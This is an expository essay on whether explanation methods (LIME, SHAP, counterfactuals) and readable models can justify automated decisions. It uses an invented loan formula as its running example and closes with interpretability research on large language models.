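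When employers use such patterns to choose between applicants, it is unclear how to treat the ones nobody can explain. The legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which is correlated with both job performance and membership in a legally protected group. They would presume that the model is using taste as a proxy for the group unless the employer can show otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that taste might instead reflect some unknown trait that does affect performance. That is possible, but the employer chose the feature and, unlike the rejected applicant, has the data to investigate it.

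## Can an explanation method say why a model decided as it did?

The invented lender could answer the refused applicant by showing her its formula. If a lender used a large neural network, she would learn nothing from seeing the weights. That lender could instead use an explanation method, a technique that describes, after the fact, what drove a model's output. Three of the best known are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. Their designers intended them for unreadable models, but the loan formula is a good test because anyone can check the results by hand.

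### A simple model around a single case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case.

LIME starts from that case and generates many variations on it. For a text, the variations leave out some of the words, and for a photograph they grey out patches of it. LIME runs the original model on every variation and records the output. It then fits a simple linear formula to these outputs, counting the variations closest to the original case most heavily. The fitting makes this sum as small as possible:

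Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a variation, f(z) is the original model's output for it and g(z) is the simple formula's output. LIME also limits the number of features in the simple formula so that a person can read it, and the formula's weights are the explanation.

If LIME may use all three features, it recovers the loan formula's weights of 5, −8 and 6 from the scores, because a linear formula behaves the same way everywhere. The yes-or-no decision is harder to explain. Suppose the variations keep income within €5,000 of the applicant's €30,000. Income then never changes the decision. Everyone with no missed payments passes, and everyone with two or more fails. With one missed payment, desktop users always pass and phone users always fail, scoring at most 49.5 points. LIME would therefore give income a weight of about zero. If the variations ranged €15,000 either way, some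 phone users with one missed payment would earn more than €36,000 and pass, so income would get a positive weight. The weight LIME gives income therefore depends on which variations count as "near" the applicant, even when the applicant and the model stay the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that no linear formula will fit a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case, but LIME can measure how well its formula fits and report that to the user. They considered the method fairly robust to the random choice of variations, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook.

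Their best evidence for LIME came from a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the model had judged one post by words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out test did not reveal this shortcut, just as it would not reveal the capital letters in the lender's files. A reader could spot the shortcut without knowing how the model worked.

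### Dividing up the difference from a reference score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on them. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, usually an average.

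The difficulty is that a feature's effect can depend on which other features the calculation has already taken into account. Shapley values average over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected score when feature i joins S.

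The earlier variant of the loan formula illustrates the averaging. In it, a missed payment lowers the score by eight points for incomes below €50,000 and by two points for incomes above that. A phone user who earns €60,000 and has missed no payments scores 70 and the applicant 47, which leaves 23 points to explain. If income changes first, the score falls by 15 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 8. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the score by 2 points, and the change in income then lowers it by 21. Averaged over the two orders, income accounts for 18 points and the missed payment for 5.

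In the original loan formula the order makes no difference. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models whose features are independent, in which each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, and that half of all applicants use a desktop computer. The average score is then 59, and the refused applicant's contributions are:

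income: 5 × (3 − 4) = −5

missed payments: −8 × (1 − 0.5) = −4

device: 6 × (0 − 0.5) = −3

These add up to −12, the gap between 59 and 47, and income is the main reason for the low score. But the lender could instead compare her with applicants who earn the same €30,000 and are otherwise average, and whose average score is 54. Income then contributes nothing, while the missed payment still contributes −4 and the device −3, so the missed payment becomes the main reason.

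Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. They examined a refused application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 when they compared the application with all others, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they compared it only with accepted ones. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought that income was irrelevant.

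Merrick and Taly also showed that "knowing only those features" has more than one meaning. They imagined a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman, and a male applicant who is good at lifting. In the company's data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it fills in unknown features from people who share the known ones, so knowing that the applicant lifts well is enough to determine that he is a man. It therefore gives lifting and sex equal contributions of 0.05, although the model ignores lifting. KernelSHAP, a widely used version that fills in unknown features from all applicants, gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. The first result would mislead anyone checking the company for sex discrimination.

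### The change that would have reversed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed leaving the model's workings aside. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan had she earned £45,000. To find such a change, a computer searches for the altered case x′ that makes this expression small:

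λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the customer's actual case, y′ is the result she wanted and d is the distance between her case and the altered one. The first term penalises an altered case whose result differs from y′, and the search increases λ until the result is close enough. The second term keeps the change small.

The refused applicant could have passed by changing any one of at least three things. She would have scored 53 with a desktop computer, 55 with no missed payment and 52 with another €10,000 of income, though an extra €6,000 would have been just enough to pass. Which change is smallest depends on how one compares euros with payments and devices. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far cases typically lie from the middle value.

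Suppose half of the lender's applicants have missed one payment and the others none. The deviation for missed payments is then 0.5, so removing one counts as a distance of 2, as does changing the device. An extra €6,000 counts as 0.6 if the deviation of incomes is €10,000, but as 3 if it is €2,000. A lender whose customers' incomes vary widely would therefore tell the applicant about her income, while a lender using the same formula whose customers earn similar amounts would tell her about the missed payment or the device.

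Wachter and colleagues studied a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what inputs would have given each student an average prediction, and the answer depended on how they measured distance from the student's real inputs. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, an unadjusted distance measure changed the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score, while an adjusted measure kept the grade average and changed the exam score to 34. For another student, the unadjusted measure produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

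For the black students in the examples, the changes included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depended on. Similarly, an applicant who is told only that she needed another €6,000 does not learn about the desktop term.

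In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) identify five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing tools produce the same type. These tools look for a change that works if everything else stays the same. Using a desktop computer would have got this applicant her loan, but it would not have helped someone with the same income and two missed payments, who would have scored 45. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer, suggest only new values, and guarantee that the suggested changes work whatever the other features are.

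Another of their types picks out facts about the applicant for which any other value would have reversed the decision. Her phone is the only single fact that qualifies, because the only alternative to it is a desktop. Income and missed payments don't qualify, because a lower income or more missed payments would not have reversed the refusal. By this standard, her phone is the best explanation of the refusal, even though it is the feature that makes the least sense to her.

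### Several correct explanations

| Explanation of the refusal | Income | Missed payment | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution compared with the average applicant | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Contribution compared with applicants on the same income | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| Score after changing this feature alone | 52 (€10,000 more) | 55 (none missed) | 53 (desktop) |

Every number in the table is correct, and the formula has only three features and no interactions. The lender could still truthfully give income, the missed payment or the phone as the reason for the refusal.

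American credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Official guidance quoted in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two ways to find them. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Neither method determines what would have reversed the decision. Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons identify what counted most against an applicant, while counterfactuals identify what to change, and that institutions rarely notice they are choosing between the two. An applicant who receives only a counterfactual might never learn which factors counted most against her.

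The advice can also be wrong in practice, because people cannot change one feature at a time. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses both income and length of employment. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise his income resets his length of employment, and may be refused again. If he stays in his job and waits for a raise, he may need a smaller increase than he was told, because his length of employment will have grown.

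These explanations can show that the device mattered, which is useful when the model is a neural network that nobody can read, but none of them gives a reason for the six points. Whether a phone is a sensible ground for refusing a loan depends on facts about borrowers, and the methods use no information about borrowers beyond what the model has.

### Testing the methods on models nobody can read

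There is no formula to check an explanation of a neural network against, so researchers have had to test explanation methods indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. A map that described the network should then have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others produced almost the same map as before, so their maps must have depended mainly on the image.

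Another test is whether different methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where, according to one method, a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while according to another it had made refusal less likely.

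Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features in some cases. For news articles, where the features were words, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate online study, the researchers asked people how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

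Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In the loan formula the gradients are 5, −8 and 6 for every applicant, so missed payments rank first, while Shapley values calculated against the average applicant rank income first. Both rankings are correct, although the gradients also depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in units of €100,000, its gradient would be 50 and income would rank first. But the data scientists in the interviews wanted consistent insights into the same prediction, so the conflicts are a serious problem for them. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that the owner of a model can make its explanations misleading.

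### What attributions fail to predict

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) set a more demanding test, asking whether a user who sees only a feature's contribution can infer what the model would do if that feature changed. People do make such inferences. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

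The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to features add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, it gives each feature the contribution that feature would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

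Suppose a user wants to know whether more income would raise or lower a score, and answers by some fixed rule based on the contribution of income. Let specificity be the chance that the rule is right when the score would rise, and sensitivity the chance that it is right when the score would fall, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then, whatever the rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

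A coin toss is right half the time in both situations and so does as well as the theorem allows.

The contributions fail because they depend on how the model scores the reference cases, which may be nothing like the applicant. Suppose the lender's model added five points for every €10,000 of income up to €50,000 and subtracted five for every €10,000 above that. Someone who earned €70,000 would get 15 points for income, the same as the applicant with €30,000. If the lender used that person as the reference, income would contribute zero to the explanation, although another €6,000 would have got the applicant her loan.

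The theorem applies to neural networks but not to the original loan formula, because it requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. It also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tabular records and three of images. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behavior near the case sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

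This is the strongest evidence against treating Shapley values as advice. It is less relevant to using them to divide up a difference, which they still do exactly as defined.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance to a model can be faithful to the model, stable when the developer trains it again, and complete in the sense of ranking every feature. Income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next a model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change, and one that stays the same must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

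Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the results, which reduced the reversals to below 1% but left some features tied. This is sensible for a developer who wants to know which features matter in general. It would help a refused applicant less, because the average does not describe the one model that decided her case. The instability does not make an explanation of her refusal false, but it suggests that the reason she got may have been an accident of training, and that she might have got a different one from an equally accurate model.

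### Which questions the methods do answer

Defenders of these methods can reply that many of the failures come from using a method to answer the wrong question. Merrick and Taly want users to choose a contrast before calculating anything. Shapley values give a definite answer to "Why did this application score 0.28 when accepted applications averaged 0.05?" but not to "Why did this application score 0.28?", which is too vague. On this view, it is not a defect that the main reason changes with the comparison group, because the question changes too. LIME estimates how the output varies near a case, as far as its simple formula fits there. A counterfactual explanation shows whether a particular change would have reversed the decision, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once more.

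This reply deals well with much of the disagreement between methods, but it does not defend SHAP against the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, who had a precise question about the model's behaviour. It also assumes that the person who receives an explanation knows which question it answers. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare explanations like LIME's to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know where it fails, whereas a refused applicant does not know how far from her own case a LIME explanation holds and could easily mistake it for a description of the whole model.

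Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, go further and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". A second algorithm produces them after the decision, and they may not contain the actual reasons for it. Babic and Cohen would rather have institutions choose openly between a readable model and a more accurate one that nobody can explain. Their criticism applies best to LIME, whose simple formula is a different model from the one that made the decision. It applies less well to counterfactual explanations. It is true of the lender's own model that a desktop computer would have changed the outcome, though other counterfactuals are equally true.

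In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli defends incomplete explanations by comparing them to the ones people accept from each other. If a judge passes a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful, people can assess that reason without knowing what happened in her brain. Zerilli thinks that explaining a model's decision in similar terms is often enough to judge whether the decision was justified, provided that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. He is right that completeness is too much to ask, but his condition is demanding, and the most popular methods often failed to meet it in the experiments on neural networks.

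Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In their example, someone suspects that a network reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 runs would detect such a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. The lender's case is much easier to test. Anyone with access to the model can change "phone" to "desktop" in the refused application and run the model again, but they would first have to suspect that the device mattered.

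## Would a simpler model do the job as well?

The invented lender's formula fits on one line, so a reader can find the desktop term without an explanation method. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that all models used for decisions about things like bail or medical treatment should be readable in this way.

She argues partly on logical grounds that an explanation that always agreed with an opaque model would amount to the same model, so nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and its user may not know which people those are. Like Babic and Cohen's criticism, this argument is stronger against LIME than against counterfactual explanations.

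She also argues that opaque models often bring no gain in accuracy. COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use, takes in more than 130 facts about each defendant, and its makers keep the method secret. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, almost three quarters of the forms would contain a mistake. On data from Broward County in Florida, a learned list of three rules had rates of correct and false alarms similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

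Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its makers published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't show whether short learned models can match complex learned ones.

### Scoring systems and additive models

A sparse scoring system assigns whole-number points for a few facts. Rudin reproduces one that a learning algorithm found for scoring the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts one point for people aged 40 or over.

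| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The algorithm looks for the points that minimise this sum:

average loss + λ × number of features that carry points

The second term penalizes length. In the three-rule list, where the loss is the share of wrong predictions, setting λ to 0.01 means training adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the predictions. Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the search much harder for a computer. People find it hard too, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a system by hand.

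A 22-year-old with two prior arrests can work out that he has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. If one of those arrests was somebody else's, he can show that he should have 1 point and a risk of 50%. A judge can see that the system leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so she knows to consider that herself. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

A generalized additive model allows more complicated relationships. In the notation of Koike (2026), in *BAM*, slightly simplified, its score is:

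score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that turns one feature into points. The loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the 1980 scorecard, the curve for time at an address had a dip, and anyone who saw it drawn could have asked why. Caruana's readable pneumonia model was also additive, so doctors could inspect the contribution of asthma on its own.

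Additive models can also include terms for pairs of features, such as a missed payment that counts more heavily at low incomes. In Koike's tests on bicycle rentals, adding pairs cut the typical error of the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive method, from 99.8 to 49.4. But a pair term is a surface, which is harder to inspect than a curve, and 13 features form 78 pairs. Koike says the learned surfaces are often so irregular that experts cannot check them against what they know. His method permits only surfaces with a single hill or valley. With 15 of them, its error on the same data was 66.0, so some of the EBM's accuracy depended on the irregularities.

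### Many good models for the same data

Rudin explains why accurate simple models should exist using the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest achievable error. A limited number of past cases is not enough to determine which model is right, so many quite different models may fit about equally well. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is that a simple model can closely approximate one of its members. Rudin presents this as a probable argument rather than a proof. Her evidence is that very different learning methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

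Suppose the lender drops the desktop term and gives everyone 3 points instead, the average that the term used to contribute:

score = 43 + 5 × income − 8 × missed payments

The pass mark is still 50. The refused applicant now scores 43 + 15 − 8 = 50 and gets her loan.

The lender tries both formulas on 1,000 past loans, and the original is wrong on 100 of them. The two formulas disagree on 60 borrowers, all of whom scored within a few points of the pass mark. Because each formula gives a yes-or-no answer, exactly one is right in each of these cases. If the original is right on 32 of the 60 and the shorter formula on the other 28, the shorter formula makes 104 errors in total. Its accuracy is 89.6% instead of 90%, a difference so small that another thousand loans could easily reverse it.

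The lender has found a simpler model that is practically as good, and it no longer has to defend the six points. But 6% of borrowers would get a different decision depending on which model it chose. This is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. The disagreement can be much larger, since two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20%.

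Rudin regards the variety as useful because experts can choose the model they find easiest to understand. This is useful to the lender, but it also means that the evidence did not determine the decision to refuse an applicant near the pass mark, which may matter if she disputes it.

### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Older evidence mostly supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well on the contest's data, and an additive model she helped build won a prize. *Interpretable Machine Learning*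 (2021), a survey she co-wrote, concludes that most methods have similar accuracy on tabular data.

More recent benchmarks are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. It ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. The standings below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lists 99 methods. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's.

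| Method | Readable? | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, an additive model | Mostly | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear formula | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

For years, LightGBM and similar methods were the usual opaque choice for tabular data. The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the additive model on about 71% of datasets, though the last column suggests the margin is usually modest. These scores reflect extensive tuning; with default settings, the additive model was slightly ahead, at 1,192 against 1,184.

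The larger gap is between additive models and tabular foundation models, which did not exist when Rudin wrote. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given some labelled cases from a new table, they predict the labels of the rest without further training. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, the last column implies that when an additive model has an AUC of 0.80, the best competing model would typically have one of about 0.84. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some orderly structure inside one such network but describes its processing as opaque.

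In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 predicted default better than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets. CatBoost is also opaque, so this comparison does not measure how much worse a readable scorecard would do.

Rudin makes the good point that comparisons of this kind treat the data as fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. TabArena does not capture such gains, because it tests every method on the data as they stand.

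A simple model may have an advantage when data change over time. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove a condition under which it does. Suppose that at one hospital the true risk for some patients is 10 points above a straight line, and a flexible model learns this gap. At another hospital, the risk for the same kind of patients is only 4 points above the line, so the flexible model is wrong by 6 points and the straight line by 4. If the risk there were 6 points above the line, the flexible model would be better. In general, the straight line has the smaller squared error when less than half of the learned gap remains in the new data.

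A linear model does not protect against an unstable relationship that is itself simple, such as the link between capital letters and default. Linear models don't show a clear advantage in practice either. Cheng and colleagues also report results for 142 datasets, some of which test predictions on later periods or new groups, and the foundation models still performed far better than linear formulas.

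No readable method is reliably the best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Additive models and learned equations usually predicted quantities best, but no ranking held consistently for yes-or-no outcomes. A lender would therefore have to try several methods, and those that search for the shortest models took much longer to train.

Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. The recent results make that proposal weaker than it looked in 2018, because a vendor could often show that its opaque model performs slightly better. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones were on the same task. That rule would still work even if readable models were slightly less accurate, and it would force vendors to look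 for a readable model before selling an opaque one.

### Images and text

Short lists of points work when each feature already means something, as income does. A single pixel has no such meaning, and Rudin accepts that sparsity doesn't help with photographs. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from the training pictures and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

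A birdwatcher can see that the network compared one bird's throat with another's, and might notice if it had matched a branch instead. But nobody can read the measure of similarity, which the network also learned. The comparisons are therefore a useful check on which parts of an image the network uses, but they reveal much less than the scoring system does. The 2021 survey nevertheless states that there is no reason to believe a readable robotic surgeon would be worse than an opaque one, a claim that goes far beyond the evidence from classifying birds. The case for readable models is even weaker for text, because no scorecard or additive model can do what a large language model does.

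### Should accuracy come first?

Some writers on medicine think that patients should not have to accept less accurate models for the sake of readability. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, describe this view before arguing against it. The view's best-known defender, the philosopher Alex John London, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance that some other benefit makes up for their errors.

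If an opaque model finds more tumours and nothing else changes, London is surely right. Hatherley and colleagues reply that other things do change, because a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. In an invented example, an opaque model detects 90 of 100 tumours and doctors act on 70% of its warnings, while a readable model detects 85 and doctors act on 80%. The first leads to treatment for 63 patients and the second for 68. Doctors might also trust a readable model when they should not, but accuracy on test cases is clearly not enough to show which model is better for patients.

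The comparison with aspirin supports this reply. Doctors could observe whether patients who took aspirin felt better, whereas the pneumonia networks did well on held-out cases and could still have led doctors to send asthmatic patients home. London's principle is sound if "works" means that patients do better in a trial, but few models have that evidence.

### Could people write the rule themselves?

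Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, considers a model that refuses a loan, with the applicant's height and a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin listed as the reasons. A bank employee can reject that decision only if she knows that those considerations are unacceptable and that others, such as the ratio of income to rent, are acceptable. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning.

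The argument has a gap, because knowing which considerations are acceptable is not enough to know the rule. The lender may be sure that income and missed payments are proper grounds but still need data to learn that one missed payment should count as much as €16,000 of income. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones beforehand.

Robbins concedes part of this. A medical model might reveal that a certain eye colour is associated with a disease, and researchers could test the link and write it into a conventional program. This is close to what Rudin recommends, since a learned scoring system is a conventional program once trained. People can examine the whole rule before anyone uses it, instead of judging a new explanation for every case. Robbins's objection is therefore much stronger against an opaque model that produces an explanation with each decision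 than against a readable one.

He also argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not the technology. He would let an opaque model pick out suspicious moles, because the result is only a biopsy and doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements of moles either. That seems too generous, since a model can also miss a cancer. But the type of decision is a reasonable basis for judging where readability is worth some loss of accuracy, and he lists loan refusals among the decisions that require reasons.

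### Strange terms in readable models

The desktop term was in a readable model from the start. The learned scoring system also has an odd term, a point for an arrest under a local ordinance, which may reflect the person's conduct or local policing. The three-rule list visibly treats men aged 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age. Measures of accuracy can't settle whether a court should allow this, because that is a question of justice.

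A lender can delete a term that it cannot justify and measure how much accuracy it loses. In the invented example, deleting the term led to four more errors in a thousand loans. The loss would probably have been larger for the German shop that Berg and colleagues studied, where customers' website traces improved predictions a good deal beyond the credit bureau score alone. A shop that kept only the traces it could explain would probably refuse some customers who would have paid and accept others who would not.

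## Can anyone tell how a language model reached its answer?

A scorecard cannot replace a large language model, so anyone who wants to know how the model reached an answer has to study the model itself. Suppose the invented lender drops its formula and asks applicants to write a letter about their circumstances. A language model reads each letter and writes the reply. The refused applicant describes her €30,000 income and her one missed payment, and her phone adds "Sent from my phone" at the end. She wants to know whether that line contributed to the refusal.

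### Letters instead of forms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes the text so far through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a refusal of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. The program usually picks partly at random, so the same letter might get a different reply the next day.

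Explanation methods built for scoring models need a fixed list of features, which a letter doesn't have. LIME can leave out words, but removing "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses the meaning of the sentence. SHAP needs an average case for comparison, and nobody knows what an average letter would be. A Shapley value for one word in a 200-word letter also averages over nearly 10⁶⁰ combinations of the other words, so software can only sample them. A counterfactual search needs a measure of distance between letters, and counting changed words doesn't capture differences in meaning, since "I rent" and "I own" differ by one word while two letters with the same meaning may share hardly any. As these problems would suggest, the methods Krishna and colleagues compared rarely agreed about which words mattered in a news article.

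The lender can still test whether a specific line, such as "Sent from my phone", affects the decision. It can run the model a few hundred times with and without the line and compare the refusal rates. But as with the X-ray watermark, somebody has to suspect the line first, and a letter contains far more details that could affect the decision than a form with three boxes.

Looking inside the network doesn't help much at first either, because an individual unit in a language model is often active for several unrelated kinds of text and so has no single meaning. The usual explanation is that a network represents many more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

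### Tracing an answer through the network

Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity that recur across units. They describe the network's activity at a given token as a sum:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern across the units, and each f is the strength of that pattern at this token. A second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder learns the patterns by minimising this:

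reconstruction error + λ × total strength

The second term works like the penalty on length in a scoring system. It pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few of the many patterns are active at once. Researchers call the patterns features, but here they are called "internal features" because they come from the network's training and are not recorded facts about a case. People label an internal feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

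In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a related technique to find about 30 million internal features in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and built a substitute network from them. For a single prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They drew a diagram of only the strongest influences.

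In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The diagram showed internal features for Dallas activating others for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was apparently both working through the state and using a memorised link between the two cities. The researchers checked the diagram by intervening in the original network. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

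This is a better explanation than any of the methods for scoring models could give, because it identifies an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then into only part of the calculation. The substitute network never matches the original exactly, so the diagram includes the difference as unexplained error. The method also does not explain why the network drew on particular earlier words at each step, so it cannot show why the network paid attention to "Dallas". Anthropic reported that reading a diagram took a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each diagram explains one token, so the lender's 300-token refusal would need 300 diagrams.

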